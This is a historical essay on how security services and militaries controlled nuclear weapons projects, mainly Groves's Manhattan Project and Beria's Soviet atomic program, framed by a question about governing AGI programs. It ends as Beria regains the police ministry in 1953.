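# Security services in charge of strategic weapons projects, from Beria's atomic bomb to AGI

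## What it means for a security service to run a weapons project

Strategic weapons are nuclear weapons and the long-range missiles, aircraft or submarines that carry them. Governments have differed over who should run the projects that build them. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938, in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb project. From August 1945 Beria chaired the Special Committee that directed it. In the late 1980s Saddam Hussein gave control of Iraq's nuclear work to Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law who had helped to run his personal security apparatus. In China the Communist Party and the army shared control, and in Pakistan the army gradually took over from civilians. The United States put the Army in charge of building its first bomb, then moved the work to a civilian commission in January 1947.

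These choices are under discussion again because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress called for a program modeled on the wartime bomb project to race to advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). What does a state gain and risk when it gives its most powerful technology to people who can also spy on and detain its citizens? Would the answer for the bomb also apply to AGI?

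A security service is a state body that gathers intelligence, guards secrets and can detain or coerce people. The standard example is the Soviet NKVD, Beria's interior commissariat. The coercive apparatus includes every body through which a state uses or threatens force, such as security services, police, prisons and armed forces. An army's engineers are therefore part of the coercive apparatus but are not a security service.

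A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a design and a delivery system. The material is plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium enriched in its rare isotope 235. The design brings enough of the material together, fast enough, for a runaway chain reaction. The delivery system is the aircraft or missile that carries the weapon to its target. In the first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, about 5,000 pounds of ordinary explosive squeezed some 13½ pounds of plutonium inward, a method called implosion. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, estimated the yield, or energy released, at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more, in a report that Wellerstein reproduces among the documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

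### Five powers

To say that Beria or Groves "ran" a bomb project is to fold together several powers that different bodies can hold:

- Building the weapon: choosing the designs, putting up the plants, letting contracts and setting the schedule.
- Controlling the people who build it: hiring, vetting, moving, watching and punishing them.
- Guarding the secrets: deciding who may know what, legislators included, and hunting for spies.
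- Custody: physical possession of the finished weapons.
- Command authority: the right to order their use.

Dividing the powers to build a weapon, hold it, order its use and guard its secrets means that each holder needs someone else's cooperation. A ruler with command authority but no custody depends on the guards at the depot. A body that both builds the weapon and guards its secrets can hide its own failures, because anyone who might expose them needs its permission to learn about them. The argument for combining these powers is speed, since one chief can quickly settle disputes between the engineers and the security officers. The Manhattan Project provides evidence for both arguments.

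### The Manhattan Project under Groves

Civilians ran American uranium research until 1942 and brought in the Army themselves. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the scientific leaders thought the Army was the organization best able to enforce secrecy in wartime. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds another reason, that the Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, and according to Atomic Archive the project operated in many ways like any big construction company. Firms and universities did most of the work under contract. When the Army gave up the project at the end of 1946, the project had a little over 5,000 direct employees and its contractors had more than 50,000. The military therefore never held all of the power to build the bomb, and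 staff could leave. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, after one month because he found the secrecy rules morbidly depressing.

Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for. Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official who became Secretary of War that September, explained in a memorandum that the money came from the engineers' budget and from a line called "Expediting Production". When the department wanted more, it told a House appropriations subcommittee in secret session, "in a general way", that the project explained the size of the request. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, eight legislators knew what an $800 million authorization in 1944 was for. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding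 the Manhattan Project* recounts that Groves said after the war that congressional leaders told their colleagues these items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned. So a few legislators did have a little oversight of the project, and they used it to stop others from asking questions.

Groves also built something close to a private security service. His security chief, a former lawyer named John Lansdale, ran a counterintelligence group that worked under a cover name inside the Pentagon and in practice answered to Groves. When the War Department began a reorganization in January 1944 that would have split domestic counterintelligence among regional commands, Groves moved the unit into his own project. It eventually had eleven branch offices. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers, carried hidden recorders, and worked under cover in the project's laboratories.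 Others served as bodyguards to leading scientists and stayed with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, almost continuously. One officer, Boris Pash, had proposed that Oppenheimer's guards also keep him under surveillance.

Pash suspected that Oppenheimer still had ties to the Communist Party, and in June 1943 he suggested replacing him as one option. Groves had Oppenheimer cleared the next month, "irrespective of the information" in the file, because he thought the project could not do without him. Four years later, Groves wrote that no agency responsible for military security alone would have granted the clearance. He was defending his own decision, but his point is serious. Groves was responsible for both building the bomb and vetting the people who worked on it, so he could weigh the security risk of keeping Oppenheimer against the project's need for him.

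Less valuable people fared worse. At the Berkeley laboratory in 1943, suspected informants lost their jobs, and the Army drafted those it could and kept them under observation in harmless posts. Haakon Chevalier, a professor of romance languages whom Oppenheimer named under orders as a go-between for Soviet intelligence, lost his university position. But the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that he ever passed on anything secret. These punishments came without trial, though they were mild compared with what the NKVD could do to a Soviet physicist.

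Everyone on the project worked under compartmentalization, the rule that a person may know only what the job requires. The Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos could exchange information only through named individuals, and not at all on certain subjects, including weapons and timetables. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pressed for a bomb, told Congress after the war that the rule had kept scientists from seeing in time that uranium-235 could be obtained in bomb quantities, and had delayed the project by eighteen months. That figure can't be checked, and Szilard was the project's loudest internal critic, so it is best read as one participant's guess. Other scientists objected more mildly. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, asked in December 1942 only that more people be exempt from the rule.

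Project officers found no Axis espionage, so apparently the secrecy worked against Germany and Japan, or they never tested it. It failed against the Soviet Union where it mattered most. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and the Army sergeant David Greenglass both passed information out of Los Alamos, and the project's counterintelligence agents learned of the leaks there only after the war. Aftergood (2014) reports in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss. In June 1945, Fuchs was handing over technical details of the bomb while nearly all of Congress still did not know it was being built.

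### What Truman knew

As a senator investigating war spending, Harry Truman came near one of the Manhattan Project's sites, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone. Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility, according to *Harry Truman*, a biography from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Nobody told him more when he became vice president in January 1945. The office did not bar him from knowing, but Roosevelt never confided in him. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that Roosevelt's earlier vice president, Henry Wallace, had sat in the small group that set atomic policy in December 1941.

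According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, Truman learned that the project existed the day after Roosevelt's death on 12 April. On 24 April, Stimson asked him for a talk on "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945). The full briefing came the next day, less than fifteen weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and lasted 45 minutes at most. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum, and Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers.

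Historians dispute how much Truman understood even then. He wrote in his journal on 25 July that the targets would be military and that women and children would not be among them. Wellerstein takes this as a sincere mistake, and says that most scholars disagree with him. He also doubts that Truman understood that two bombs would be dropped in quick succession. Groves recalled that there was no formal written order from the President for the attacks. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third plutonium core would be ready early. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on the memorandum that it was not to be dropped on Japan without the President's express authority. On this evidence, the first two bombs were dropped under a general approval, and the President's control over each further bomb became explicit only after Nagasaki.

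### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In October 1945 the administration backed a bill, named May-Johnson after its sponsors, that would have kept much of the wartime arrangement. The bill would have set up a commission of military and civilian experts rather than simply leaving the Army in control (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Patterson told a House committee that the War Department wanted to be relieved of its responsibility (Truman Library, *Legislative hearings*). Some of the project's best-known physicists, including Enrico Fermi and a hesitant Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, did not. According to Atomic Archive, they had put up with military control in wartime and wanted free scientific exchange back. It adds that they particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, which were ten years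 in prison and a $100,000 fine. The bill stalled in the Senate and Truman dropped it.

Senator Brien McMahon offered a civilian alternative that December. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. According to Atomic Archive, he also objected to civilians keeping the weapons. But the Nuclear Museum credits him with persuading Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board. The House wanted one soldier on the commission itself, but the Senate insisted on five civilians and prevailed, Time reported. Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946.

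The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* divided the powers Groves had held. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission, whose members needed Senate confirmation, took ownership of all fissionable material and atomic weapons. It could make bombs only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year. The FBI investigated the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was to see secret data, but the Commission decided whether to grant access. Military officers on a liaison committee could take a disagreement to the service secretaries, and a secretary who agreed could take it to the President. A joint committee of Congress had a right to be kept "fully and currently informed". Each chamber supplied nine of its members, no more than five from the same party.

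The scientists lost on secrecy, however. Congress kept long prison terms for leaks. It also went beyond May-Johnson's ten years by allowing death or life imprisonment, if a jury recommended it, for passing secrets with intent to injure the United States. Daily work changed less than the law did. The Commission took over at midnight on 31 December 1946. One month later its first members, Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues (1947), wrote in the *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that they had kept the Army's security measures in full force, told the staff to carry on as before, and made the Army's district engineer acting deputy general manager. The takeover did change whom these people answered to and who could question them.

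The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 settled custody of the weapons only provisionally, and *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, reports that the dispute had returned by the summer of 1947. The law let the President order weapons delivered to the armed forces. Truman's administration feared that soldiers might use them too early, so the Commission kept almost the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military acquired nearly all of it. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, published by The President and the Bomb, points out that Congress wrote nothing into the law about use. The President kept command authority by practice, even after the military took custody of the weapons.

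### Who held what

Of the four other states, only the Soviet Union and Iraq put someone from the security services in charge of the project. China's premier coordinated the work through the Central Special Committee from November 1962, alongside the army. In Pakistan, generals came to supervise two scientific organizations. Stalin and Saddam Hussein kept command authority for themselves rather than giving it to Beria and Kamel. The entries below describe the years in which each state was building or first holding its weapons. China publishes little about warhead storage, so its custody entry relies largely on outside research.

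| Case | Building | Control of the people | Secrets | Custody | Command authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–1946 | Army engineers, through contractors | Groves's staff | Groves's counterintelligence unit, with the FBI | Army | President, explicitly from 10 August 1945 |
| United States, 1947–1953 | Civilian commission | Civilian commission, after FBI checks | Civilian commission and FBI | Civilian commission, for almost all weapons | President |
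| Soviet Union, to 1953 | Special Committee under Beria | Beria's officials and the security organs | State security | The atomic agency under Beria's committee | Stalin |
| China | Party and government committee under Premier Zhou Enlai, with the army | Party and army | Party, army and police | Army missile force | Party leadership, through the Central Military Commission |
| Pakistan | Two scientific organizations, under army control after the 1977 coup | Army | Army and military intelligence | Army-led Strategic Plans Division | National Command Authority, with the army dominant |
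| Iraq | Scientists under Hussein Kamel from the late 1980s | Kamel and the security services | Security services | None: Iraq never finished a nuclear weapon | Saddam Hussein |

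## How Beria ran the Soviet atomic project, 1944–1949

### The project under Molotov

For most of the war the Soviet bomb project was a small laboratory that could not get uranium, and Beria did not run it. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Stalin ordered the first research in September 1942. In February 1943 the State Defense Committee, the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, set up a regular project. According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, supervised the work, and Beria, as his deputy, supplied it with intelligence. The physicist Igor Kurchatov became scientific director and head of a new institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2, which had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists.

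Beria had been slow to take the atomic bomb seriously. In October 1941 a Soviet agent passed on a British report that concluded one was feasible. According to Holloway, Beria suspected disinformation, and the German army was also driving on Moscow. Beria wrote to Stalin about the British work the following March, and Kurchatov first saw the report that autumn. By then Kurchatov was short of uranium. He wanted 200 tonnes of the metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for an industrial one, and he had 700 grams of powder left from before the war.

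In November 1942 the State Defense Committee ordered the commissariat for non-ferrous metals to mine uranium in Tajikistan. The work went badly, according to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. Donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths, 75 to 100 kilos at a time, and a tonne of concentrate took about 2,000 tonnes of ore. One plan called for 450 students to work at the mine during their holidays. The commissariat could not find volunteers, and at the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry employed about 500 people.

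### The mines go to the NKVD

On 8 December 1944 Stalin signed the decision that moved uranium mining and processing to the NKVD. Beria's deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin took charge. He had directed construction of the NKVD's mines and smelters at Norilsk, in the Arctic, so he knew both heavy industry and forced labor. He got a new department, Directorate No. 9, and a research institute to study the ores and work out how to turn them into metal.

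The NKVD could move people to the uranium mines without their consent, though it had no special knowledge of uranium. In February 1945 its leaders decided to staff the mines with Crimean Tatars already deported from their homes and with convicts from other camps who had been geologists, chemists, mechanics or mining engineers. In May the State Defense Committee merged the Central Asian mines and plants into one enterprise, Combine No. 6, under an NKVD colonel. By August, 2,295 prisoners were working there.

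Accounts differ on when Beria took over the rest. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the whole project passed from Molotov to Beria at the end of 1944, and that Beria was always looking for more things to control. Shamberg dates the change to August 1945 and adds that Kurchatov had been openly dissatisfied with Molotov. The project was still small in early 1945. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for about 400 more people for the laboratory, including support staff.

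### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a top-secret State Defense Committee decree that expanded the atomic project from laboratory research into an industry. The decree had thirteen clauses (State Defense Committee, 1945).

Clause 1 named the nine members of the Special Committee, none of whom represented the Red Army. Beria was chairman. Georgy Malenkov ran the Communist Party's apparatus, and Nikolai Voznesensky ran Gosplan, the state planning committee. Boris Vannikov was the munitions commissar, and Mikhail Pervukhin was a deputy premier with experience of the wartime project. Zavenyagin and Vasily Makhnev, the committee's secretary, came from the NKVD. The two scientists were Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist who had worked for years with Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge.

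Clause 2 put all work on uranium under the committee, including research, prospecting, the processing industry, the building of plants, and the bomb. It also covered deposits abroad, including those in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Someone had added the most sensitive words to the original by hand, and Shamberg concludes that the leaders did not trust their typists. Clause 3 set up a Technical Council of eleven members to examine plans and designs before the committee did. Eight were scientists, but the chairman, Vannikov, was an industrial manager.

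Clause 4 created the First Chief Directorate to manage the laboratories, mines and plants. Under clauses 5 and 6, the committee would write the work plan for Stalin's approval and could give orders that other ministries had to carry out. When it needed a formal government decision, it went directly to Stalin, not through a minister.

Clause 7 let the committee decide for itself how much money, labor and material the First Chief Directorate needed, and required Gosplan to supply them. Clause 8 created a department inside Gosplan for this purpose. Clause 9 hid the cost under the heading "Special Expenditures" and excused the project from registering its staff with the finance authorities. Groves had also used a vague budget line, but to hide the bomb from Congress, whereas Stalin was hiding it from his own officials.

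According to the distribution list, only Beria, Molotov, Voznesensky, Malenkov and the trade commissar, Anastas Mikoyan, received the whole text. The finance commissar received only clause 9. Kurchatov and Kapitsa were members of the committee but are not on the list.

Clause 10 released Vannikov from the munitions commissariat and made him head of the First Chief Directorate. His deputies included Zavenyagin and Pavel Meshik, a general from wartime counterintelligence who took charge of security. Clause 11 barred every organization and individual from interfering in the directorate's work, or even asking about it, without special permission from the State Defense Committee. Clause 12 gave the Special Committee ten days to list the institutes and factories it wanted to take over.

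The last clause instructed Beria to organize foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, and put him in charge of all work in this field by the state security commissariat and military intelligence. It gave this power to him by name, not to the committee. In September he set up Bureau No. 2, which translated and processed the intelligence. Pavel Sudoplatov, an NKVD general, headed the bureau, and one of his deputies was Naum Eitingon, who had organized the murder of Leon Trotsky.

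Stalin dissolved the State Defense Committee that September, and the Special Committee became a committee of the Soviet government. It kept its powers for almost eight years.

### Beria without the NKVD

For most of the atomic project, Beria ran it as a deputy premier, with authority that came from the committee's decree and from Stalin. He stopped heading the NKVD around the turn of 1946, when Sergei Kruglov succeeded him. That spring the commissariat became the interior ministry, or MVD, while a separate ministry, the MGB, handled state security. Short accounts of the Soviet bomb nonetheless tend to say that the head of the secret police built it, and Shamberg writes as though Beria led the interior ministry throughout.

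The mines left the NKVD shortly before Beria did. In October 1945 the First Chief Directorate took over Directorate No. 9, the uranium institute and Combine No. 6, but often the same men stayed on. Zavenyagin became Vannikov's first deputy, and Alexander Komarovsky, who had headed the NKVD's construction administration, joined the directorate to manage its building work.

From then on the MVD's industrial construction department built the project's plants and commanded both the prisoners and the military building battalions. The MVD also guarded the project and helped to seal the closed cities, and until 1952 the police controlled and guarded the uranium mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In a 1949 exchange that Medvedev found in the archives, Beria's old ministry turned down a minor request, though it would not have done so for a reactor. The president of the Academy of Sciences had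 asked Beria for prisoners to build a garage and some apartments. Beria forwarded the letter to the MVD's construction directorate and asked what was possible, and its deputy head replied that the Academy should do its own building.

The NKVD also brought uranium and specialists from Germany. In May 1945 Zavenyagin led a mission there that included the physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, and they found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, which became fuel for the first Soviet reactor. About 200 German specialists followed, and by the end of 1948 there were some 300, counting skilled workers. Shamberg says they accepted contracts, while Holloway speaks of them as taken. They may both be partly right, since the Germans were signing contracts with an occupying power. Directorate No. 9 housed two groups in sanatoriums near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, where the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz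 worked on separating uranium isotopes. Nikolaus Riehl worked outside Moscow on producing pure uranium metal and later received the country's highest civilian honor, Hero of Socialist Labor. The project kept all the Germans away from the design of the bomb.

Soviet scientists had broad authority over the scientific work. Kurchatov advised on everything from reactors to enrichment, and he chose plutonium as the main route to the bomb. Kikoin led the work on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. Khariton became chief designer of the weapon in April 1946, when the government created KB-11, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, in the monastery town of Sarov. He worked alongside its director, Pavel Zernov, who came from the ministry that built transport machinery.

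Zernov and Vannikov were arms-industry managers rather than police or scientists. Managers who had gained experience running arms factories during the war held many of the project's senior posts. In late 1947 the project brought in Boris Muzrukov, who had run the country's biggest machine-building plant since 1939, to direct the plutonium works in the Urals.

### The prisoners

Forced labor was the police's largest contribution. The table gives the camp counts that Medvedev collected, mostly from a Russian reference work on the camps and from interior ministry files. Each site had one or more code names.

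| Site | What prisoners built or dug | Number of prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | Uranium mines and ore plants | 2,295 in August 1945; 7,210 of about 18,000 workers in 1950 |
| Chelyabinsk-40, Urals | The first plutonium reactor, and the plants that extracted the plutonium and made it into metal | 10,000 in the first transfer, July 1946; 20,376 at the end of 1947 |
| KB-11 (later Arzamas-16), Sarov | The weapons laboratory and its town | More than 10,000 at the end of 1947 |
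| Sverdlovsk-44, Urals | The uranium enrichment plant | 10,000 in August 1949; more than 18,000 in 1950–1951 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26, Siberia (begun 1949) | Reactors and a plutonium plant inside a mountain | 27,314 at the start of 1953 |

These figures are not exact. Shamberg gives 7,000 prisoners for Sverdlovsk-44, well below Medvedev's count, though he may be describing an earlier year. Prisoners also built the Moscow laboratory where Kurchatov worked. His deputy, Igor Golovin, recalled in 1989 that the institute's social club had once been a prison with machine guns in its corner towers, and that all the specialists knew about it.

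At Chelyabinsk-40 the workforce of prisoners and soldiers reached about 45,000 in 1948. Soldiers dug the foundation pit for the reactor and prisoners put up the walls. Many of the soldiers had been prisoners of war in Germany or had lived under German occupation, and the army would not let them go home. One of them remembered that the men's food, clothing and barracks depended on who had freed them, and that those freed by the Americans got the worst. Medvedev sees no real difference between the soldiers' battalions and the prison camps, since the same MVD department ran both.

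In the mines of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, most of the workers were German prisoners of war, almost 50,000 of them in 1948, and interned civilians. In 1949 the Soviet Union got nearly 980 tons of uranium from eastern Europe, compared with about 200 tons from its own Combine No. 6. According to official figures that Holloway cites, the whole project had a workforce of more than 600,000 in 1951, including 200,000 miners in eastern Europe, over 100,000 people looking for or mining uranium in the Soviet Union, more than 200,000 builders, and about 100,000 people in the laboratories and plants.

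The camps had their own incentive system. At the enrichment plant, a prisoner who beat the daily quota by 151% had that day counted as three days of the sentence. But early release threatened secrecy, because freed prisoners could tell people where they had been. In August 1948 an amnesty freed 2,292 prisoners at KB-11, but the MVD would not let them leave the site. In December it ordered that 2,000 people who had finished their sentences there be sent to a special camp in Magadan, on the Pacific coast of Siberia. More than 5,000 released prisoners, soldiers and family members from the atomic sites followed by ship in 1949. They were under contract and under guard, and had no right to leave. In January 1952 there were 10,348 of them.

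The MVD's combined power over people and secrets went far beyond anything Groves had. It exiled people for knowing the location of a building site, even though nobody suspected them of anything, whereas Groves's officers had at least suspected the people they punished.

### How Beria kept control

Each nuclear plant had one of what Holloway calls "Beria's representatives", who acted as a kind of deputy director and kept an eye on everyone else. Khariton once sat next to one of these men at a dinner in the Urals. The officer told Khariton how many letters he received denouncing him and added that he didn't believe any of them, presumably to reassure him, though Khariton also learned that there was a file on him.

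The committee set deadlines for each part of the work and held ministers responsible for meeting them. A decree of June 1946 gave KB-11 until 1 September 1947 to produce experimental bombs, assigned pieces of the design to half a dozen institutes and factories, and required monthly progress reports. Beria traveled constantly to the sites. Vannikov and Kurchatov lived next to the first industrial reactor for more than a year while it was being built.

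Beria also funded parallel efforts in case one failed, as the Manhattan Project had done. To separate uranium isotopes, the project pursued both gaseous diffusion and a method that used a giant electromagnet, and nine institutions competed to make the barriers for the diffusion plant. In 1948 two groups began to study hydrogen bomb designs, one under Yakov Zeldovich and one under Igor Tamm. Only Zeldovich's group saw what the spy Klaus Fuchs had reported about American thinking. Andrei Sakharov, a young member of Tamm's group, came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953.

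Beria and Kurchatov used spy reports to check the physicists' work. By July 1943 Kurchatov had gone through 237 reports from the United States. He could show some of them to Khariton and a few others, but had to hide their existence from everyone else. So he gave his colleagues directions whose source he could not explain, and they did the calculations and experiments themselves. If their answer agreed with the American one, both became more credible. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that this won Kurchatov a great reputation for scientific intuition. Many of the scientists assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem.

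The Soviet scientists' work also served as a check on the foreign intelligence. Kurchatov feared at first that the foreign reports might be fabrications meant to mislead Soviet science, and Beria had suspected his own best agents. Testing each source against the other was sensible for Beria, who trusted neither and could not judge the physics.

That last weakness shows in two stories. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, Beria looked at the instruments and asked how he could be sure it was running. At the plutonium plant, he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew that a piece of metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel it, because it was warm. Beria objected that someone might have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see whether it cooled down, and Beria walked away.

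After February 1947, KB-11 was fenced off and left off every map, and its residents could not use the town's old name. The designers used code names for the parts, and people did not know what the group next door was making. At Chicago, by contrast, Compton had been able to ask for exceptions to the secrecy rules. Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov tell of a manager in the design department who, in August 1953, leaned against the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and complained about excessive secrecy. He had just heard the premier announce that the country had a hydrogen weapon, and he did not know who had built it.

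Beria also used threats. The enrichment plant in the Urals broke down continually after its first stages started in 1948. Beria visited, listened to Kikoin and the other specialists, and told them that the country had given them everything they asked for and that they had three months to fix it. If they failed, they should "prepare rusks", the dried bread that people took with them to prison. Shamberg takes this from the memoir of a senior official in the project, and there were no minutes, so the wording is approximate. Before leaving, Beria also arranged for prominent chemists to look at the plant, and their suggestions led to new motors, replacement machinery and a workshop to dry the air. The plant still reached only 75% uranium-235 when the bomb needed 94%, so the electromagnetic plant had to do the remaining enrichment.

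Missing a deadline did not automatically mean prison. KB-11 missed its deadline in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin. In February 1948 the government attributed the delay to the novelty of the work and unforeseen difficulties, and set a new deadline of 1 March 1949 for the plutonium bomb. The project missed that deadline too, after leaks shut the first industrial reactor for two months and the repair exposed workers to severe radiation.

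### Kapitsa's letter

Kapitsa, a member of the Special Committee, objected to Beria in a letter to Stalin on 25 November 1945, three months after the decree. He credited Beria with energy, quick judgment and an eye for what mattered, but complained that Beria, Malenkov and Voznesensky behaved in the committee like "super-humans". He wrote that Beria held the conductor's baton, but that a conductor has to be able to read the score. Kapitsa had offered to teach him physics, but nothing had come of it.

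Kapitsa's main complaint was that Beria and the other officials treated scientists as assistants, when he thought the project would succeed only if scientists led it. He proposed attaching a senior scientist to each high official as a kind of scientific commissar, to make sure that the official's decisions made scientific sense. Because scientists were not being given this role, and his relations with Beria were already bad, he asked Stalin to release him from the project. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, which he described as useful advice and not a denunciation.

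Stalin released Kapitsa in December. In August 1946 Kapitsa also lost the directorship of his institute, the Institute of Physical Problems. By 1948 the government was assigning the institute bomb work by decree. Kapitsa was never arrested, and Shamberg remarks that very few people who confronted Beria were so lucky.

It is less certain why Kapitsa survived. Historians often repeat a story that Stalin told Beria he could have Kapitsa removed but must not touch him. The story is hearsay, though it fits the outcome. Kapitsa was famous in the West, and over his life he wrote Stalin about a hundred letters, which Stalin apparently read, though he answered only two. Kapitsa had also criticized the project's management without opposing the bomb, and had asked privately to leave. Other scientists stayed out too. Sakharov turned down invitations to work on the fission bomb more than once before he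 was drawn into the hydrogen project. In Holloway's reading, a scientist could refuse to take part, but giving moral reasons in public would have been dangerous.

Kapitsa's criticism was partly right. Beria never came to understand the physics, as his questions about the warm plutonium show. But he left Kurchatov free to make the technical choices, and Khariton, who had no reason to flatter him after 1953, called him a first-class manager who could finish any job.

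### Physics and the purge of genetics

In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied the existence of genes, won Stalin's backing for a campaign that drove geneticists out of their posts and closed their laboratories. Party ideologists had prepared a similar case against physics, claiming that relativity and quantum mechanics were "idealist" because they made reality depend on the observer. They planned a national conference for March 1949 to condemn both theories, but the authorities called it off.

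Physicists later explained this with a story that Beria had asked Kurchatov whether the two theories were idealist and should be abandoned. In this account, Kurchatov answered that giving them up would mean giving up the bomb, and Beria took the matter to Stalin. The story comes from memory and passed through several people, but the dates support it, since the conference would have opened five months before the test, in the weeks when the project was making its first plutonium.

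There is better testimony for a smaller case. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at KB-11, had openly defended genetics and criticized Lysenko, and a party commission came to investigate. Khariton told Holloway that he went to Beria and said the laboratory needed Altshuler. Beria asked whether he really needed him, Khariton said yes, and Altshuler stayed. The case closely resembles Groves's decision to clear Oppenheimer in 1943. In both cases, the man who had to deliver the bomb could overrule the people who judged loyalty, and he kept the scientist.

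Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Beria protected the Jewish scientists only because they were useful. Khariton's background counted against him. He was Jewish, he had taken his doctorate in Cambridge, Lenin had exiled his father, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. One personnel report criticized him for caring too much about professional qualifications and too little about politics when he hired people. Beria's protection did not automatically extend to the scientists' families. After the test, the government granted the leading participants the right to educate their children at any Soviet university, although education was already free. Shamberg, whose friends used the privilege, explains that in 1949 it was nearly impossible for a Jewish student to enter a good university, and that Jewish participants had asked for a document that would force rectors to admit their children.

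### The test and the list

By the second half of 1945 Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Khariton and Kurchatov decided to copy it. Khariton defended this decision for the rest of his life. He and Smirnov wrote that, given American power at the time, it would have been irresponsible to choose an untried design for the first explosion. He also told Holloway that they were under pressure to be quick. Shamberg puts more weight on the politicians, who doubted that Soviet scientists could produce a design of their own and wanted the one that had already worked. The two explanations are compatible, since a copy gave Khariton his best chance of a successful explosion and Beria something to compare the result with.

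By 1948, KB-11 was studying a better design of its own, but it slowed that work to finish the copy of the American bomb. It tested its own design in 1951, and that bomb weighed about half as much as the American type and was twice as powerful. Most of the people who built the 1949 bomb learned only in the 1990s that they had copied a Los Alamos design.

The test took place on a dry plain about 170 kilometers from Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Engineers had surrounded the tower with houses, a stretch of railway, shallow tunnels to imitate a subway, 53 aircraft, 25 tanks and self-propelled guns, and more than 1,500 animals. Beria arrived three days early. The bomb exploded at seven in the morning on 29 August 1949. Beria kissed Kurchatov and told him that failure would have been a great misfortune.

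Beria then had a doubt, and asked Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist at one of the observation posts, whether the explosion had looked the same as the American tests at Bikini, which Meshcheryakov had attended in 1946 as a Soviet observer. In one account Beria telephoned him; Holloway, who met Meshcheryakov in the 1990s, says Beria drove over. By Shamberg's account, Beria called Stalin only after getting the answer. The next day he and Kurchatov reported in writing that the yield was at least 10,000 tons of TNT. The army did not get the weapon. When KB-11 built further copies in 1950, it took them apart and stored them itself.

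On 29 October the government handed out graded rewards. Thirty-three people became Heroes of Socialist Labor, 260 received the Order of Lenin, 496 the Order of the Red Banner of Labor, and 52 a lesser medal. Khariton received a million rubles, a limousine, a furnished mansion, a country house, and free travel for his family. His deputies received less money and a smaller car, but no mansion.

According to a well-known story, Beria had prepared this ranking in case the test failed. Those who became Heroes would have been shot, those who received the Order of Lenin would have gone to prison for 25 years, and so on down. Khariton and Smirnov attribute the story to project veterans who said they had heard conversations about it, and Shamberg repeats their account. In Holloway's version, Beria took the list of punishments, crossed out "execution" and wrote in "Hero of Socialist Labor".

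No one has found such a list, and Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he doesn't think it existed. The story could easily have grown from a joke about the award decree, which sorted hundreds of people by importance, and what the same order would have meant if the August test had failed. But Khariton, who knew Beria and was well placed to judge whether the story was absurd, thought it worth printing. The scientists had heard of the rusks, or of similar threats, and believed that their lives might depend on the test. That belief is well documented, including in Sakharov's memoirs, and it would have affected them whether or not Beria ever wrote a list.

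## Beria's arrest and control of the atomic complex, 1953

### What Beria held after Stalin

Beria's authority over the atomic project depended on Stalin, who died on 5 March 1953. That day Beria proposed Georgy Malenkov as premier, and Malenkov named Beria one of his first deputies. The new government merged the state security ministry into the MVD and gave the combined ministry to Beria, who had not headed a police ministry for seven years. He now controlled the secret police and its wiretaps, the Kremlin guards, his colleagues' bodyguards, and the ministry's own troops.

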